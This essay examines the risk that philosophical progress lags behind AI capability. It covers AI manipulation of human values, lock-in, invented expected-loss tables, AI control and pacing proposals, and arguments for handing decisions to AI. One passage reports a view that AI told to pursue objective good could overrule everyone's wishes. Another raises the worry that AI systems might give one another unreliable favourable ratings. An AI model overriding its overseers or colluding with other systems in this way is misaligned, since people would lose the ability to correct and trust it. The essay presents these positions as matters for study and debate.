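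An AI could not always settle these choices by asking. The interaction might be too complicated for any human to follow, or there might be no time to wait for an answer. Asking could also be manipulative. Suppose an AI asks someone whether it may encourage her to save money by reminding her of her children. It predicts that she will agree if it describes the plan as "helping you act on what you care about" and refuse if it describes it as "using your guilt". Both descriptions are accurate, so the AI would determine her answer by choosing which one to use.

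Carlsmith has similar worries about honesty and about early decisions on space and world government. He also worries that a wrong approach to decision theory could lead to disaster in conflicts or negotiations between AI systems. He thinks some decisions about space, unlike the problem of manipulation, might wait until safe AI can help with the philosophy.

Dai has described two related problems that he thinks AI safety researchers neglect. In the first, AI does what its users want but accidentally corrupts their values. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or put them in situations so unfamiliar that applying their values would give essentially random answers. It might also invent entertainment they could not resist, or answer a sincere request for moral advice with a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Dai accepts that some of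 this would happen without AI, but he expects AI to make it worse by developing such technologies faster than people learn to handle them, which is the harm a wider gap would do.

The other problem is that people could deliberately use their AI systems to change other people's values for their own benefit. Dai points out that attack is easier to learn than defence, because an attacker can check whether the target has adopted the intended values. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. Verifiability bias would therefore favour the attacker. People who are sure of their values can block outside messages, but those still working theirs out need to hear from others.

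One commenter replied that people can reason slowly and explicitly, which should help them notice when an unfamiliar case has misled their intuitions. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can go wrong in the same direction. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where humans had already exploited such weaknesses. Slow reasoning is a defence, and the effects of AI persuasion fade, which suggests that slow reasoning or ordinary forgetting often counteracts it. The experiments cannot show how well slow reasoning would work against much more capable systems that people consulted every day.

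Dai also thought Christiano's argument gave too little weight to people who are confident in mistaken ethical views. Their AI systems could defer to them perfectly and still help them do terrible things. He gave the example of someone with godlike power over a simulated world, and doubted that most people in that position would eventually discover their mistakes. Human control of AI therefore keeps a decision reversible only if the people in control remain willing to reconsider it.

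### What survival leaves undecided

MacAskill gives a different reason to expect a large loss from a wider gap. A civilisation could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved. Suppose people have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding extinction or a similar catastrophe this century, and that if they do, the future will on average be worth 10 per cent of the best they could realistically hope for. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 per cent of the best future's value. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every future without a catastrophe as good as the best one would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, though he concedes that improving those futures is probably harder than preventing catastrophes.

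He and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, with great wealth, personal freedom and no war. On some moral views, this society could still go badly wrong. Its inhabitants might treat digital minds as tools, or fill the universe with blissful beings that had no knowledge or friendship. Or they might insist on rich and complicated lives when only pleasant experience mattered. They could make any of these mistakes and still be content, so they would have no reason to look for it.

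The essay models this by treating the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If one factor is close to zero, the future has little value even if it does well on all the others. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03. The best future in a thousand scores about 0.48, roughly 15 times as much.

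The result depends heavily on the form of the model. With two factors, the average score would be 0.25, and with ten it would be about 0.001, but nobody knows how many factors there are. If the model averaged its five factors instead of multiplying them, getting one completely wrong would lower the score by at most a fifth of the maximum. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects that none of the factors can fall below zero, although people could easily produce a future that was worse than nothing. That would make some philosophical mistakes worse than the model allows.

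Even if few possible futures are great, a great future may still be likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Engineers could see whether an aircraft flew, but people aiming at the best future would have no comparable test, so the analogy is weakest where philosophy is hardest to check. MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he has "no clue" what a good society shared with AI would look like.

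Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that every year of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of happy lives, but that utilitarians should still care more about reaching space safely than quickly. Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) raises the possible stakes much further by suggesting that even more value could lie beyond this universe. If people live in a simulation, for example, their descendants might be able to influence the larger universe containing it. They would have to work out whether this was possible, whether it was wise and how to value whatever they found there. For most of these questions, no experiment could correct a mistaken answer.

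This resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to justify paying. Dai was unsure whether the objection applied. He was proposing only that people become wise enough to decide about the possibility later, not that they act on it now. A later reviewer agreed that people with present-day brains should not try to influence other universes. The decision therefore has no early deadline of its own. Slow philosophy would matter only if people first closed off the option, for example by fixing their values permanently or giving all their resources to someone who would never consider it.

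### An invented estimate

A simple estimate of the expected loss from one decision is

*L* = *p* · *r* · *v*.

Here *p* is the chance that people lock in the decision before thinking about it enough, *r* is the chance that more reflection would have led them to a better decision, and *v* is the share of the future's value that the better decision would have saved. The figures below are invented.

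| Decision | Chance of early lock-in (*p*) | Chance that reflection would improve it (*r*) | Value at stake (*v*) | Expected loss (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral status of AI systems | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Division of space resources | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3% |
| Rules for AI influence | 30% | 40% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Free bus travel for pensioners | 1% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0000005% |

The gap causes only part of this loss. Suppose the chance of early lock-in on the moral status of AI systems would still be 12 per cent if AI sped up philosophy as much as technology. The expected loss would then be 1.8 per cent instead of 3, so the wider gap accounts for an expected loss of 1.2 per cent of the future's value. Someone who judges by expected value and gives extinction a value of zero should think this as bad as an extra 1.2 per cent risk of extinction.

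Even this assumes that people would act on a better answer if they had one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that future leaders might know what was right and not care, or that political systems might stop those who did care from getting their way. If people would act on the answer only half the time, the loss from the gap would be 0.6 per cent. The losses in the table are also not independent. A bad rule on AI influence could make people reason worse about digital minds and space, so the total loss from it would be larger than the figure in its row.

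### Disagreements about facts and about values

Optimists and pessimists about the gap disagree partly about how soon people will make irreversible decisions. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes several developments as fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive now, including institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. MacAskill, who wrote the essay, says in a summary on the EA Forum that he is not very confident that such events will occur, but thinks them likely enough to prepare for. *AGI and lock-in* argues that AI as capable as humans would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Even if this is feasible, people might never want to do it, or might never agree on which values to preserve.

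Lock-in may also happen without anyone choosing it. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill expects people to leave more and more decisions to AI advisers as their trust grows, while a handful of companies determine how those advisers use their discretion. Each step would be reversible on its own, but after many such steps, a society might no longer have anyone able to make those decisions without AI.

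People who agreed about all these facts could still disagree about how much better the best futures are than merely good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure this with gambles. If someone would hope for a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction over a guaranteed common-sense utopia, she thinks the utopia is less than 60 per cent as good as the near-best future. She might still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

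Many people would hope for the guaranteed utopia, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the opposite view isn't intuitively obvious. But a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, may consider a flourishing galaxy billions of times better than a flourishing solar system. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* stresses that even on that view, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be far happier than the present world.

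The next table shows how much the two disagreements matter. It assumes that reflection would improve the decision half the time.

| | Mistake costs 5% of the future's value | Mistake costs 90% of the future's value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of early lock-in | 0.125% expected loss | 2.25% expected loss |
| 40% chance of early lock-in | 1% expected loss | 18% expected loss |

The largest estimate is 144 times the smallest, because estimates of the chance of early lock-in differ by a factor of 8 and estimates of the value at stake differ by a factor of 18. Evidence about technology and politics could narrow the range of plausible figures for early lock-in, but it couldn't settle how much a near-best future is worth, which is a hard-to-check question in ethics. People therefore have to estimate the harm from slow philosophy before some of the philosophy they need for the estimate has been done.

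### If there are no moral truths

Even if there are no moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, as moral anti-realists hold, a wider gap could still do harm, because people can make decisions that they would reject if they thought longer. MacAskill suggests that an anti-realist can replace the realist's idea of the correct moral view with the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. In the formula, *r* becomes the chance that this reflection would change the decision.

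The estimate may still fall, because different people could reach different conclusions after reflection. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* says that ethics has many "free parameters". Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which kind of experience is best, and if anti-realism is true, there is little reason to expect reflection to make them agree.

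Suppose a decision is sure to be locked in early, and reflection has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a better choice that would save 30 per cent of the future's value. If everyone would agree on that choice, each person's expected loss from early lock-in is 15 per cent of the future's value. Suppose instead that reflection would divide people evenly between two incompatible choices, and that each side would have an even chance of getting its way. If the other side's choice would be no better or worse for each person than the original decision, the expected loss falls to 7.5 per cent. Each person then has half as much reason to want more philosophy before the decision, but that could still be a strong reason.

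This calculation depends more on the chance that people's ideals would converge than on whether moral realism is true. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* observes that a realist and an anti-realist can agree that everyone would reach the same ideals after enough reflection, or that they never would. An anti-realist who expects convergence should therefore use the higher figure, and a realist who expects permanent disagreement should use a figure closer to the lower one.

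An anti-realist may also care less about reflection than about the values she has now. If she is sure that she wants a future full of natural human lives, she may not mind that longer reflection would have changed her view, and her *r* will be close to zero. But this protects her only from mistakes about ultimate values. She could still be wrong about which digital minds can feel pain, or fail to notice that two of her values conflict.

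Manipulation could even do more harm if anti-realism is true. If there are moral truths and careful thinking tends to lead towards them, people whose values AI has distorted might eventually correct those values. But if there are no moral truths, they would be reasoning from the distorted values, with no independent truth to lead them to the views they would otherwise have reached.

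## How to choose a response

People who expect a wider gap to do serious harm have five main responses: keep AI under control and accept the gap for now, slow technical development, fund more philosophy, postpone irreversible decisions, or hand some decisions to AI. The best choice depends on why philosophy lags, how much safety each response gives up, what has to be true for it to work, and how soon anyone would notice it failing.

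### Keep control and accept the gap for now

This response does not address the causes of the gap. It gives up the least safety in the short run, because people never have to rely on AI work they cannot check. Supporters such as Xu and Greenblatt expect philosophy to catch up later, during a long reflection or with the help of more trustworthy AI.

Moral and philosophical work has to catch up before people make irreversible decisions. The invented society, for example, needs 10 units of philosophy within five years and produces 1 a year while its AI is under control. If trusted systems arrive after three years and raise the rate to 4 a year, it will have 11 units by the deadline, but if they arrive after four years, it will have only 8.

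Failure would be hard to notice because nothing would go visibly wrong while the society waited. The best warning sign would be if the expected date for trusted systems kept getting later while the date of the decision stayed the same.

### Does control buy time?

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, November 2025) argues that solving some safety problems may leave less time to solve others. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see or understand it, so that they are unlikely to release an AI system before someone solves it. An example is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release the system anyway. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so the release may come before the illegible problems are solved.

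Suppose the visible problems would take people ten years to solve without AI, the hidden ones would take fifteen, and companies will release a powerful system as soon as they have solved the visible ones. If controlled AI speeds up work on the visible problems by a factor of 2.5, the release comes after four years. If it doesn't help with the hidden problems, people will have done four fifteenths of that work by then, instead of ten fifteenths. AI would have to speed up work on the hidden problems by at least the same factor to keep that share from falling. Dai's argument is therefore much stronger if controlled AI speeds up checkable work more than other work and the visible problems are mostly checkable.

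But a visible problem can be hard to check. Leaders might understand that digital minds could suffer and still have no test for it. They could then delay the release until they had an answer. This is why Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would delay a release even for visible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that his argument then applies to whichever problems would delay a release. If no problem would, solving the visible ones loses no time, but control doesn't gain any either.

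Another commenter thought that work on a risk is most productive once the risk is visible, because people can then run experiments. They also disputed Dai's example of Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted the post. They argued that Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model over poor written guidelines for its behaviour, so better guidelines would make the model safer without leading to an earlier release. Others noted that legibility comes in degrees, and that people often come to understand a problem by working on it while they only half understand it.

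Dai also anticipated a reply, which he attributes to Christiano, that people may have to solve some visible problems before they can solve the hidden ones. Carlsmith relies on this idea in his plan to start by automating checkable research. Dai would ask whether some problems are even less visible than the ones such a plan is meant to reach.

Wentworth worried less about the release date than about progress on visible problems making the hidden ones worse. His main example was training models on human approval. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this can leave in place the mistakes people don't notice.

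These replies show that control gains time in some circumstances but not others. Researchers could find out which circumstances are more common by recording what delayed past releases. If companies usually released a model soon after fixing a particular problem, Dai's concern would be justified. If release dates mostly followed those of competitors, fixing visible problems would have done little to bring releases forward.

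### Slow technical development

Slowing technology postpones the decisions it forces on people, which gives philosophers more time even if they work no faster. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith supports preparing to slow AI development when safety requires it. He is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country, and more pessimistic about restraint between countries. A regulator can require companies to prove that their AI systems are safe without developing any itself, as aviation regulators do with aircraft.

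Restraint between rival countries is harder, though perhaps not hopeless. Carlsmith imagines that rushing to build superintelligence carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction if one's own country gets there first and 60 per cent if the rival does, but only 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose a future in which humanity survives is worth 1 if one's own country leads it, *x* if the rival does, and the average of the two if they share it. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.45(1 + *x*), so holding back is better if *x* is more than about a ninth. Each country then has a reason to hold back as long as it expects the other to. But a government that doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever its rival does.

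Carlsmith thinks a pause of a few years may be feasible but doubts one could last decades. Governments can monitor large data centres, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power AI needs. He cites an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI did the research.

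A pause also has safety risks. It could concentrate power in whoever enforces it and give authoritarian countries time to catch up. People would also remain exposed to other dangers that safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If that were the only drawback, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the expected loss from AI by more than 0.1 per cent of the future's value. In the earlier invented estimate, the loss from premature decisions about the moral status of AI systems was 3 per cent, so a year's delay would have to remove only a thirtieth of that loss.

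#### The 2026 calls for pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a much milder slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies and governments in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

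Amodei wants to use the time mainly for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other aims as better operations, more testing and a better understanding of what happens inside models. He also says society needs time for public deliberation, but his plan doesn't include moral philosophy.

A delay of a year or two may be too short for philosophy to catch up. If AI doubles the speed of technology alone, the invented society reaches its deadline with 5 of the 10 units of philosophy it needs. A two-year delay would raise that to 7, but the society would need a five-year delay to reach 10. If the long reflection would take a century, as Dai thinks fairly likely, two years is 2 per cent of it. A short delay would be more useful for a narrower task, such as agreeing on temporary rules for the treatment of digital minds.

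A slowdown could also delay AI systems that might help with philosophy. This matters less under Amodei's proposal, because philosophers could keep using existing models and companies would continue training new ones. But if philosophers need much better AI to make progress, the extra time may help them little until that AI is available.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei that companies should control the pace of frontier AI development, but governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

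In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) ruled out a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. As a first small step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly inadequate. If the critical stage lasted six more generations of models, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total at most 84 days.

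In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. It is reasonable to hope that this is true of engineering faults, but it is less plausible for philosophical mistakes, which a careful company could make while following all its procedures.

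Supporters of a slowdown should decide in advance what philosophical work they want from it. If it ended before anyone did that work, it would have failed in its philosophical purpose, even if it had made AI safer.

### Pay for philosophical work and for AI that helps with it

Funding can directly address some causes of the gap, such as the lack of commercial demand for moral philosophy. It adds little safety risk if people continue to check the results, but it could backfire if developers made AI more persuasive without making it better at philosophy.

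One early attempt was a competition that Owen Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts announced in April 2024. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt reasoned that the world's direction will depend on people's choices, and that people choose better when deep and wise thinkers advise them. He offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on how AI could take over some of that thinking.

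The competition received 90 essays, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000, for essays on wisdom and AI. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000, Chris Leong $4,000 for essays on training wise AI systems, and Gabriel Recchia $3,000 for asking whether people should simply build more datasets. In his summary for AI Impacts, Ruthenis says that philosophy and wisdom still lack the proper operationalisation that anyone would need to build a machine to produce them.

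The competition therefore produced ideas about how to automate philosophy, but the prize-winning essays are not evidence that anyone can do it. AI Impacts noted that only one entry was obviously written by a language model. Two years later, the Forethought-funded AI Philosophy Competition required AI to write most of each essay. Organisers now expect much more of AI, but that doesn't show that the essays will be good.

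The sums are also tiny compared with the cost of the work. By the earlier calculation, grading enough answers to train a small model on philosophy could take about 40,000 hours, which would cost $4 million at $100 an hour. At that rate, $25,000 would pay for 250 hours. The competition's modest results are therefore weak evidence about what much larger funding could achieve.

If the main obstacle were the time people need to review philosophical arguments, more money would help little unless it paid for reviewers or better review methods. Some of the money could go towards exposing hidden problems, which may be easier than solving them. For example, to persuade a government to delay a decision about digital minds, philosophers only have to show that the question is open and that a mistake would be serious.

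Dai isn't confident that even this will work. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he lists problems he has tried to explain, including AI's need for philosophical competence, and says it is hard not to feel some hopelessness about making them all visible to the people who matter. He hopes that future AI advisers might understand them, but they would need to be good at philosophy, and he thinks most people still don't see why that matters.

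Counting essays and prizes measures activity, which funders could easily mistake for success. They would learn more by asking independent judges a few years later which results still held up and whether those results had changed anyone's decisions.

### Postpone irreversible decisions

People could put off irreversible decisions until philosophy has advanced enough to guide them. The long reflection is the most ambitious version of this idea. In a comment on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai says humanity should not attempt the transition to advanced AI now. He would stop AI development and patiently work out what matters before continuing. He thinks stopping involves the fewest radical changes and so the fewest surprises.

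Someone would have to enforce the delay. A government could ban its own companies from settling space, but a single foreign expedition might still claim resources that nobody could later take back. The enforcer would therefore need to watch every country able to launch an expedition and be strong enough to stop any launch. An organisation with that much power could impose its own values on everyone, which is one of the outcomes the delay is meant to prevent.

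Carlsmith raises the same difficulty about AI development, because no neutral body exists to tell rival powers when to stop and when to proceed. He suggests that dividing oversight among several independent bodies, and giving their powers an expiry date, could limit abuse. But expiry dates make a long delay fragile. If a rule lapses every ten years, governments have to renew it nine times for it to last a century, and if each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of passing, the rule has a 63 per cent chance of lasting that long.

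By Carlsmith's figures, a century of waiting would also carry a roughly 10 per cent risk from other existential dangers, unless people had already found ways to reduce them. A long reflection therefore makes more sense after people have safe and powerful AI than before.

Even with enforcement, somebody has to do the reflecting. One of Dai's commenters suggested that people could leave most philosophical problems until after they had built an AI system that accepts correction. The commenter conceded that the public might then push to replace right answers with wrong ones, and proposed selecting talented philosophers from around the world and isolating them from public pressure. The philosophers could work in 20 separate groups, with one group chosen at random at the end and its conclusions put into practice only after 30 years. Anyone who corrupted a single group would have only a 5 per cent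 chance of affecting the result. But the organisers would need a way to recognise talented philosophers, and the public would have to accept conclusions it had no part in reaching.

Some decisions are also hard to postpone. If a government puts off deciding whether digital minds have rights while companies continue to run them as software, it has in effect decided that they have none for now. To keep the question open without risking their suffering, it would have to stop companies from creating such minds. Dividing up space is easier to postpone, because leaving a distant galaxy alone for another 50 years barely reduces what people could eventually do there.

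A delay would be failing if governments kept granting exceptions or if some people used the time to gain advantages that others could not undo. It could also fail by becoming permanent if the people enforcing it decided that no answer would ever be good enough.

### Hand some decisions to AI

A handoff gives AI systems the authority to make important decisions, so people no longer have to check each conclusion before acting on it. This would address whatever part of the gap comes from control. It also gives up the most safety, because people would rely on the AI's aims and judgement where they are least able to check them.

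In an interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, Adelstein argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He thinks that locking in present human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that letting the future drift would be barely better. He favours building AI systems that people trust to do reflective moral philosophy. His case is strongest if the best futures are far better than good ones and people are unlikely to reach them by their own reasoning.

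The interview describes several ways humans could hand over power to AI. Voters could elect AI representatives, or countries could give political rights to digital minds. If those minds deserve rights and vastly outnumber humans, ordinary democratic principles might require that they hold most of the power. People could also gradually lose their influence without ever deciding to give it up.

Adelstein leans towards telling the systems to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to coincide in the end. If they don't, a system told to do what is objectively good could overrule the considered wishes of everyone alive.

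Moorhouse doubts that AI systems can evaluate each other's philosophy as well as Adelstein's plan requires. If he is right, people could hand over authority to AI systems because of unreliable, favourable ratings the systems had given one another. The two also discuss how developers might reject moral conclusions that seem weird to humans and so lock in something mediocre. A handoff might then preserve the limits in human judgement it was meant to overcome.

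#### Should people be able to take power back?

If people can reverse a handoff, they can correct the AI's mistakes, but they can also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose an AI decides a yes-or-no question, and people review its decision as well as the reviewers in the earlier invented example, who rejected 40 per cent of unsound philosophical arguments and 20 per cent of sound ones. If the AI is right with probability *a*, a reversible handoff ends with the right decision with probability

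0.8*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*).

A binding handoff leads to the right decision whenever the AI is right, which has probability *a*, so a reversible one does better only if *a* is below two thirds. People's intervention lowers the chance of a right decision from 80 to 72 per cent if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but raises it from 50 to 60 per cent if the AI is right half the time.

People have to know how good an AI is before they make a binding handoff to it, because they give up the power to correct it. If they misjudge the AI, they may never be able to undo the mistake. They might also become better judges over time, and a binding handoff would prevent them from using that better judgment. A reversible handoff is therefore the safer way to begin, especially with decisions whose results people can observe within a few years.

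Even then, failure could be hard to notice, because the AI might explain its mistakes persuasively. Warning signs would include independently trained systems giving different answers, or officials finding that they could no longer do the work themselves. People should also periodically test whether they can take back a decision they have handed to the AI, because they may have lost the ability to do so even if the rules still allow it.

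### A short decision guide

People can combine some of these responses. A government could keep AI under control, pay for philosophy and postpone a few irreversible decisions. Others conflict, because a binding handoff would end people's power to continue a long reflection, and a severe slowdown might delay the AI that philosophers need.

| Response | Findings that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Keep control and accept the gap | The important decisions are still far off or easy to reverse, and solving visible problems does not bring releases forward much |
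| Slow technical development | Technology is forcing decisions soon, rivals can verify each other's restraint, and philosophers could use the extra time well |
| Pay for philosophy and AI that helps with it | Poor training or lack of demand holds AI back in philosophy, and people can recognise the improved work |
| Postpone irreversible decisions | Only a few decisions are irreversible, and someone can block them without gaining the power to make them alone |
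| Hand some decisions to AI | Tests on checkable questions prove to be a good guide to uncheckable ones, AI does clearly better than people, and people can still take the decisions back |
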